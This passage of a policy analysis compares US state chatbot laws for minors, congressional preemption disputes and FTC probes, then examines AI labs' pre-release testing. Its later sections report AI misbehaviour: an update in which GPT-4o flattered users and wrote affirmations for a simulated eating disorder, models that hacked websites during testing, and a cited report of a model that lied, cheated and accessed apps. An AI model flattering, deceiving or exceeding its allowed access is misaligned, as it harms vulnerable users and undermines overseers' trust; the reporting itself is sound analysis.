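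In Idaho the helper is almost certainly exempt. Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) excludes a chatbot that is a feature within another application or website, as long as that application or website is not itself a conversational AI service, and an ordinary search engine isn't one. If the company moved the same helper to its own website, Idaho's law would probably cover it, and protect a student having exactly the same conversation there, unless the helper was limited to a "narrow and discrete topic".

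New York's new law would almost certainly cover the helper, because it applies to any generative AI system that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. Its exemptions for research and technical assistance apply only to chatbots that cannot respond on other topics.

The table compares the five states' rules for minors.

| Law | Which chatbots it covers | When the rules for minors apply | Who can sue | Applies from |
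|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 | Those capable of meeting social needs | When the age check identifies a child, or for all users if the operator prefers | Prosecutors and harmed children | Mostly July 1, 2027 |
| New York S. 9051 | Nearly all | Unless the operator has determined that the user is an adult | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Those that simulate a relationship in three specified ways | When the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor | Injured users | January 1, 2027 |
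| Washington HB 2225 | Those able to sustain a relationship | When the operator knows that the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Users, under the state's consumer protection law | January 1, 2027 |
| Idaho SB 1297 | General chatbots that are not part of another service | When the operator has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | Attorney general | July 1, 2027 |

A broad definition of a companion chatbot covers many chatbots that aren't marketed as companions. IAPP's *A view from DC* mentions ChatGPT as an all-purpose service that people often use like a companion. A law limited to products marketed as companions would not have covered ChatGPT, the chatbot in the Raine case. But an analysis on LexBlog warned that Washington's definition could arguably cover many other common products. Their operators may have no reason to think they run a companion chatbot. A broad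 definition with precise exemptions is the better choice, because a chatbot's makers can't know in advance which users will come to depend on it.

### The template that Google supports

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* investigated Idaho's bill and five others, in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Nebraska. All six resembled Oregon's law but contained similar changes that would benefit companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. The bills limited lawsuits by injured people, and the most restrictive left all enforcement to the state attorney general. The bills also applied the rules for minors only when the operator had a high degree of knowledge about the user's age, or only to minors who had an account.

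Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Transformer inferred from the similar wording that somebody had coordinated the bills, but did not establish who wrote them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill and said Google was consistent in what it asks of lawmakers. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an NPR investigation published in September, reported that Google was pushing for loopholes while helping to write such laws, and that tech companies were trying to get key products exempted.

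The opposition was strongest in Colorado. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana had died by suicide after using chatbots, campaigned against the state's chatbot bill. The campaign group Tech Oversight alleged in its newsletter *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* that Google lobbyists had written the bill. The state Senate passed it by 24 to 11.

The exemption for chatbots inside other services is the hardest of these provisions to justify. It keeps a minor feature in a product such as a photo editor from subjecting a company to a chatbot law, but Idaho's exemptions for narrow topics and productivity tools already cover many such features. A chatbot in a social media app can also discuss suicide as freely as a standalone chatbot can. And the exemption favors companies such as Google and Meta, which can add chatbots to their large existing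 services, over rivals whose main product is a chatbot.

Business groups have a better argument for leaving enforcement to attorneys general. They have long maintained that private lawsuits encourage excessive or frivolous litigation, which is a real risk when a law is vague and lets plaintiffs collect at least $1,000 per violation. But an attorney general's office may lack the staff or money to bring cases, as Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which favors stricter rules, told Transformer. Idaho also caps civil penalties at $500,000 per operator, a trivial amount for a company of Google's size, unless the actual damages are higher. Another clause shields a model's developer from liability under the law when a different company operates the chatbot, which benefits every developer that rents out its models.

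The rules on age are the hardest part of the template to judge. Under Idaho's law, a 15-year-old counts as a "minor" only if the operator has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty of the user's age. Jaisimha calls such a provision a "technical loophole", because a company can avoid its duties by not finding out a user's age. Bagchi, by contrast, fears that even Hawaii's wording could push companies toward age verification or toward collecting too much data on how people behave. He told Transformer that there is no way to verify a minor's age "without being privacy invasive".

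An operator that has to recognize children from their conversations must analyze everyone's conversations, including those of adults discussing their health or marriages. California reduces this problem by passing along an age bracket instead of an identity document. New York requires operators to offer at least one method of checking age that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately afterward unless another law requires them to keep it. These methods still expose people to some risk, but far less than a database of scanned passports would. Sharing an age bracket also seems a small intrusion compared with what users voluntarily tell a companion chatbot.

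Some states changed the template, though Idaho's law kept all its main features. Colorado's final law requires operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages, and so does Georgia's in some circumstances, as Tobey and colleagues note. Of the twelve states' laws, only Hawaii's has no exceptions for business chatbots and narrow functions. Pressure from parents and safety groups may explain some of these changes. Nebraska has a chatbot law too, although Transformer had expected the state's bill to die in committee. Arizona was not among the twelve states.

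Sam Hiner, of the Young People's Alliance, warned that weak laws would let legislators feel they had solved the problem. That may happen in Idaho. But California replaced SB 243's rules for minors within a year, so an early law doesn't necessarily prevent a better one.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

In January 2026 three consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, published their own model legislation, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). It reuses language from existing laws and bills where possible. It is also meant to withstand constitutional challenges, because industry groups have sued to block other technology laws.

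The consumer groups' bill treats chatbots as products, which would settle by statute a question that Judge Conway could only partly answer in the Garcia case. A family could then argue that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm, without first having to argue that product liability law applied.

The two templates assign the risk of unforeseen harm differently. Under Idaho's law, an operator complies by following a short list of rules, even if its chatbot turns out to be dangerous in a new way. Under product liability, the company generally pays for harm caused by a defect, whether or not legislators foresaw the problem, so it has a reason to look for dangers that no statute mentions. Product liability also makes the cost of releasing a chatbot hard to predict, and a start-up might respond by excluding minors or leaving out useful features.

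The consumer groups' approach is better suited to a technology that changes every few months, because a legislature that meets for part of the year can't keep a list of prohibited features up to date. The weakness of this approach is that a family still has to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Specific rules such as California's time limits apply from a fixed date, whether or not anyone has been hurt. States could use both approaches, and SB 1119 leaves a company's duties under other laws intact.

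### Different rules in each state

Operators that serve the whole country will have to comply with all of these laws. From 2027, they must remind minors every hour in Washington and at least every three hours in Oregon that they are talking to a machine, while Idaho will accept a permanent on-screen notice instead. Gluck expects that some operators may send hourly reminders to all users to avoid having to work out who is a minor.

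Reminders are easy to standardize across states, but New York's limits on memory are harder because they affect how the product works. An operator can build a separate version for New York's teenagers or change the product for teenagers everywhere. If it does the latter, New York's legislature has in effect set the rules for young people in Texas, who had no say in them. Opponents of this patchwork want Congress to override the state laws, which it has not done. Without a federal standard, though, the alternative to a patchwork is that most states have no specific rules for chatbots. The differences also let observers compare New York's approach with California's. Gluck told Levy that both could serve as models for other states in 2027.

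### What the laws require before a release

State chatbot laws place few limits on how quickly a company may release a new model. Most of the twelve states require operators to have a suicide protocol to offer a chatbot, but an operator can usually keep its existing protocol when it switches to a new model. Separate state laws on frontier models address the models' most dangerous abilities.

SB 1119 comes closest to regulating releases. It counts any update that materially changes how a chatbot performs as a substantial modification, so an operator would need a new risk assessment whenever it moved its chatbot to a much stronger model. But the law sets no minimum period for testing, and the operator does not have to send the assessment to anyone or wait for approval. A company could rush its tests, as the Raines accuse OpenAI of doing with GPT-4o, and still comply, as long as it documented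 them and took reasonable measures against the risks they revealed.

The audit requirement could cause a longer delay. Once it takes effect, a large operator must complete an audit before releasing a modified chatbot if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An outside audit might take weeks, during which a competitor could release its product. The operator therefore has a strong reason to conclude that the risk has not increased, and no official checks that conclusion before release.

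## Why Congress has not passed a chatbot law

Most members of Congress say they want to protect children from chatbots, but members still disagree about how much responsibility for children's safety to place on companies and whether a federal law should override state laws, which is called preemption. A federal law could replace the differing state rules with one standard. In 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved one chatbot bill unanimously, the Senate Commerce Committee approved two more by voice vote, and the House passed its own package. None of these measures appears to have become law by early December.

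### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without any federal rules to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, backed a similar ban in the Senate. Republicans could lose the votes of only three of their 53 senators, so Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, a compromise. The ban would last five years and exempt some state laws on children's safety. Blackburn accepted, then backed out less than a day later, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reported that week.

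On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because the ban had clearly lost by then and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn objected that states would lose their power to protect children before Congress had passed any protections. Republican leaders tried again in the fall, through the annual defense bill, and failed.

### Why an executive order can't override state law

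President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes the order as one of three White House tactics, along with lobbying Congress for preemption and pressuring Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

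The order does not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and statutes passed by Congress override state laws that conflict with them. A president can tell federal officials how to use the powers they already have. A federal agency can sometimes override state law by issuing a regulation, but only if Congress has given it authority over the subject, and no statute gives any agency general authority over chatbots.

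The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. It could argue that one state's chatbot law burdens commerce in all the others. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even those raised in other states. The administration can withhold money from states only if Congress has allowed it to attach such conditions to the funding. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

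Trump also asked advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding state protections for children. This exception applies to the proposed law and doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a chatbot law for minors, though such a lawsuit would be politically awkward. The order doesn't seem to have deterred state legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, and most of the chatbot laws in force or due to take effect came after the order.

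### Children's safety as a bargaining chip

The White House published its proposals on March 20, 2026. WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them as recommendations to guide Congress, so they have no legal force. They included a federal framework that would override state AI laws, tools to help parents manage children's online activity, and safeguards against sexual content and content that encourages self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave the plan little chance of passing in April, partly because Congress also had to deal with the Iran war and government funding before the midterm elections.

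By June the White House was trying to trade children's safety rules for preemption, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*. Zweifel-Keegan blames disputes among Republicans for the failure of earlier attempts.

This trade explains much of the stalemate. Members who want preemption have little else to offer that is as popular as protecting children, so they would lose their best leverage if they let a children's bill pass alone. Members who want to keep state laws would rather pass the children's bill alone, and they may prefer to wait if it comes only with preemption. Both groups can sincerely support protecting children and still prefer no bill to the other group's bill.

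Some members have tried to make preemption more acceptable. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed limiting it to three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A Senate draft in September paired preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

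### How the bills would protect children

Suppose a 15-year-old wants to use a companion chatbot. The main bills would each handle this differently.

The GUARD Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would ban companion chatbots designed to simulate relationships with minors and would require age verification. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that the bill would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and would create criminal penalties for companies that make sexually explicit chatbots available to minors. The ban would be only as effective as the age check, and adults who want a companion would have to prove their age too. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected that the bill's definition of a chatbot could keep children from low-risk tools such as language-learning bots.

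The CHATBOT Act, which Cruz wrote with Republican John Curtis and Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff, would require a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account. The account would start with the most protective settings, and parents could oversee their child's activity through a family account. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts, as Cruz explained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. They would have to refer a child who seemed suicidal to a crisis service and also notify the parents if the child's account was linked to a family account. California's SB 1119 lets the operator choose between those two steps.

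The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the CHATBOT Act. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) accepts that Congress should examine how minors use AI but calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate". That label is a little unfair, since a permissive parent could simply consent. But a parent who thinks a 17-year-old should decide alone would still have to get involved, and a teenager whose parents are absent or hostile could lose access to a chatbot for homework as well as for companionship. K-12 Dive reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also told senators the bill raises "significant constitutional concerns". These concerns are serious. When the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, it doubted that a state could require children to get their parents'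 permission before hearing ideas.

A companion measure, Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can keep and use memories of their conversations. According to Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026), Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period because memory helps with tasks such as learning a language, while Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was risky for children. Cruz's proposal would avoid some of the problems with New York's rigid limit. The committee also removed the bill's private right of action, so families could not sue under it. EPIC regretted the removal in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

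The SAFE KIDS Act, from Curtis and Schiff, would put more of the work on companies. Before making a chatbot available to children, they would have to assess the risks and add safeguards, and they would then have to pay for an independent audit every year, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The 15-year-old could use the companion, but it could not mimic human emotions to isolate the child or encourage unhealthy dependence. Of the bills, this one would do the most to address testing before release, and its audits would be twice as frequent as California's. Senator Curtis's office says that Cruz put several of its ideas into the CHATBOT Act, but Cruz's description of that bill mentions neither risk assessments nor audits, so those ideas may not have been included.

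The House package, the KIDS Act, would require the least of chatbot companies. It would require parental controls, make chatbots disclose that they are AI and bar them from claiming to be licensed professionals. A March version also required chatbots to suggest a break after three hours of continuous chatting, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. Under the package, the 15-year-old could probably keep talking to the companion for as long as the parents allowed.

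| Bill | Main mechanism | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Age checks and a ban on companions for minors | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in April 2026; no date for a vote in the full Senate as of June 12 |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and family accounts | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on August 5; needs a vote in the full Senate |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limits on advertising and memory | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on August 5; needs a vote in the full Senate |
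| SAFE KIDS Act | Risk assessments and yearly audits | Introduced on June 23 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| KIDS Act | Disclosure and parental controls | House passed it on June 29; needs the Senate's approval |

All of these bills concentrate on minors. Liu reported that the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner groups criticized the Senate package for lacking enforceable AI rules on transparency and discrimination that cover people of all ages. Some of the lawsuits against OpenAI are over the deaths of adults, which supports the groups' concern.

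### What separates the House from the Senate

The KIDS Act passed the House with only 11 votes to spare under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill was a compromise between Republican Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. To reach a deal, they left out a duty of care and the preemption of state AI laws, both of which matter to senators, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

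The duty of care comes from the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, which mainly covers social media, games and messaging. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the House committee dropped the duty in March. KOSA passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 and had 76 cosponsors in August 2026, and many senators therefore regard the duty as the bill's main purpose. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Cantwell and Blumenthal had urged the House to reject the package because two very different bills called KOSA could cause confusion that would help technology companies.

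David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a serious objection to the duty. He told Liu that it would let the government define lawful speech as dangerous to minors and make platforms suppress it. A narrower duty, limited to features such as notifications and endless scrolling, would partly avoid this problem. But a chatbot's features are hard to separate from its speech, as the Garcia case showed.

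On preemption, the House bill is supposed to set a floor, so states could adopt stricter protections. But 44 attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger state laws, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited their warning when she voted against it. Many Senate Republicans and technology companies complain instead that the bill would leave state AI laws in place.

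Senate procedure makes these disagreements harder to overcome. A bill that a committee approves, even unanimously, may never get a vote in the full Senate. To pass it quickly, supporters need the consent of every senator. If one objects, they usually need 60 votes and several days of the Senate's time. Senators who want preemption in a children's package therefore have many chances to delay a package without it.

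### The case for federal restraint

Supporters of preemption argue that AI products cross state borders and that a company shouldn't have to design a separate chatbot for each state. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned in May that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Many members of Congress share this worry, which ML Strategies' *AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* (2026) describes as the main reason for the growing interest in a national framework. A patchwork would be hardest on small companies, because a start-up with ten employees, unlike OpenAI, probably can't afford lawyers in twelve states.

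Others object to what the laws would require. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy approaches that failed for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children can still use helpful tools. Advocates of restraint also point out that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against companies that deceive consumers, which reduces the need for a new regulator.

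State officials mostly accept that one national standard would be better. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's chatbot law, told Tulfo and Liu that she would prefer national rules for consistency, "but we can't wait". She worries that a federal law would weaken what states have already done. Steve Padilla, who wrote California's first chatbot law, thinks states can set standards that influence the rest of the country.

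Uniformity is a good reason to replace twelve state laws with one adequate federal law, but it was a poor reason for the 2025 ban, which would have removed the state laws without putting a federal law in their place. A federal floor, which sets minimum standards, would protect children in states that have no chatbot law, but companies would still face different rules in stricter states. Only a federal ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules, would give companies uniformity. California replaced its own law quickly, but a ceiling would prevent it from correcting a weak federal law in the same way.

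Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, wants stricter rules than either side proposes, and stricter than those in any of the main chatbot bills. Bernstein told Tulfo and Liu that companies should have to ensure their products are safe before release and recall them if they prove dangerous, even if that means "some time off the market".

### What the Federal Trade Commission has done

The FTC has investigated companion chatbots, but it had published no findings by late June 2026. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test these chatbots and limit their effects on children. In the FTC's announcement, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he wanted to protect children while keeping the United States a leader in the industry.

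The FTC issued these orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It asked about the available personas, user engagement and companies' internal governance. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, warned at the time that such studies often take years, because staff have to review the answers, write a report and get the commission's approval to publish it. In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the report was still to come. States had to write most of their chatbot laws without it. The report would inform the agency's own enforcement, though Ferguson suggested a cautious approach at first. It would also give legislators evidence from company records, which they otherwise see only in lawsuits.

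The FTC moved faster after AI models hacked websites during testing. By September 30 it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On October 14, the day eight states sued OpenAI, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas cover marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, and the FTC also plans to make executives testify, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Unlike the study, this investigation can lead to a lawsuit. It concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, which could include misleading claims about safety, but it isn't specifically about companion chatbots.

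The FTC's existing powers only partly substitute for a chatbot law. Apart from privacy rules for children under 13, the agency has few specific standards to enforce, and it can't simply order every operator to check ages or limit how long a 15-year-old can use a chatbot.

### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will then decide which bills get hearings and will be able to subpoena company executives. Pallone is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee and has promised a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech", according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026). Lawyers interviewed for that article also expect close scrutiny of the FTC, including its decisions not to act. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reported the next day that the result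 disrupts Republican plans to preempt state AI laws.

The Democrats will still need Republican votes. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election and estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted for it.

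In another Cato analysis, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason to write light-touch rules that Trump would sign. Trump might also accept a children's chatbot law without preemption, since his own framework endorsed several of the protections and few presidents would want to veto such a bill. He would be less likely to accept a broad duty of care for AI companies.

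Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A Democratic majority won't automatically settle the dispute between the House and Senate, because Democrats are divided over it too. Pallone negotiated the House package, which has no duty of care, and Cantwell, who would probably chair the Senate Commerce Committee, told the House to reject it.

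## Testing time and release dates, 2024 to 2026

No American law sets a minimum period for testing a chatbot or the model behind it, so each developer decides how long to test. A developer that fears losing to its rivals can shorten testing without users noticing. The most direct evidence that this happens comes from OpenAI's employees and outside testers, who have described the company's testing to journalists more than once.

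### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. The Raines allege in their lawsuit that Altman moved the launch up to beat Google. A July 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished in the Sun Journal, supports their account of the testing but does not mention the conference. Three people told the newspaper that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date that the company's leaders had set.

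The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, under which the company checks whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by making it easier to build a biological weapon. OpenAI invited its staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers squeezed the checks into a single week despite employees' complaints. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

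A member of the team that ran the tests disagreed, saying that a week had been enough, though he acknowledged that the timing was tight. His team had spent the previous weeks on practice runs and had arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

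The fallback plan is a good argument for OpenAI, because a bad result would not have forced anyone to cancel the launch, and people find it easier to report a problem when doing so has smaller consequences. But the team also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, that the rushed schedule would leave it little time to analyze the results.

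Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing suggests that the testers missed any catastrophic abilities. The tests covered catastrophic risks, so another month of testing would probably not have helped Adam Raine. They matter mainly as evidence of how OpenAI treated a new safety procedure when it conflicted with a launch date. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on long-term AI risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

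### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI employees and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but by then sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The article also quotes a current tester as saying that the company should be "more cautious, not less" as its models improve. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times also found that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was spending fewer resources on reducing risks.

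Five days after the report, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. METR, a nonprofit that tested o3 before its release, wrote under its own name that it had conducted the tests in a relatively short time. That is stronger evidence than an anonymous quote, though METR was only one of the groups that tested the model.

OpenAI's defense was that automation had made testing faster. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on April 15, the company said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated tests that "can keep up with this faster cadence". Experts would still investigate more slowly to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

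This argument is partly convincing. Automated tests can run thousands of questions through a model in an afternoon, and an update to a familiar model should need less investigation than GPT-4 did. But automated tests only cover problems someone has already thought of. People who look for unexpected problems need time to use the model, and shorter deadlines hurt their work most.

The number of days is also a crude measure. The "one week" for GPT-4o leaves out the practice runs and the tests of the earlier version, while the six months for GPT-4 may include weeks when little happened. A tester who checks for one danger may not know what colleagues are checking. None of the insiders could observe how long OpenAI would have tested without competitors, so their reports are better evidence that testing got shorter than of why it did.

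Release dates are easier to find than testing dates, but a list of both for each model would be better evidence. It would show when testers received the final version, when they finished and when the company released it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, followed within weeks by GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But a company can test several models at once, so short gaps between releases don't prove that each model got less testing. Developers could settle much of this dispute by stating in every system card when testers first received the final version.

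Anthropic's experience suggests that frequent testing can make tests worse. Until October 2024, its policy required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. Anthropic then changed this to six months because the shorter schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This reason is plausible, and it applies even more to a company that ships an update every ten weeks, though a critic could call the new rule weaker.

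### The update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out one of these updates to GPT-4o. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

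*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the causes in unusual detail. During training, a program scores the model's replies using several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The program then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

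An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to quit a secure job to sell homemade candles. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and a model trained with those weights learns to flatter even though the users and their opinions are the same.

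The update did well on the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it. Results generally looked good on the automated tests, which cover personality as well as skills such as math and coding. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to cause harm. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. No test before release measured flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

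The only warning came from expert testers, who talk with each new model before release. Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief mistake could reach many people.

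OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely. It also started adding tests for flattery to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would give more weight to the impressions of people who had used a model. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it had thought the change was minor. It promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

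This episode is weaker evidence of a race for speed than the GPT-4o launch is. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or rival, and the update would probably have passed another month of the same tests. Competition could still have contributed by influencing what OpenAI measured. A company competing for users has a strong reason to trust their approval, and OpenAI used that approval both to train the model and to justify releasing it. Many people enjoy flattery, so this method could make a chatbot both more popular and less safe.

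The quick reversal supports OpenAI's old argument that it can find and fix some faults only after a release. But users noticed this fault within days because it was obvious. A chatbot that gradually makes a few vulnerable people more dependent on it would be much harder to spot so quickly.

### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* on August 8, 2024, 87 days after it launched the model. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The public was therefore already using GPT‑4o before outsiders could read the full assessment behind the decision to release it.

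Other companies have been late too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its term for a system card, about three weeks later. It had called the first release experimental, as it had with Bard. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card about six weeks later.

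When a company publishes a model's card late, outsiders can't question the test results before people start using the model. They also have a harder time telling whether the company tested first or filled gaps afterward. The delay doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor, because the company may have had the results all along. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it.

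### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Fear of falling behind can also influence a company's written rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for weakening safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The stated purpose of this last condition is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

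These conditions are useful, particularly the public announcement, but they still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a great deal. If a rival released a model that would help anyone attack a computer network, the danger to the public would already have risen, and OpenAI could argue that loosening its own safeguards would add little to it. OpenAI would still have to keep stronger safeguards than the rival, but that is easy when the rival has almost none. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter.

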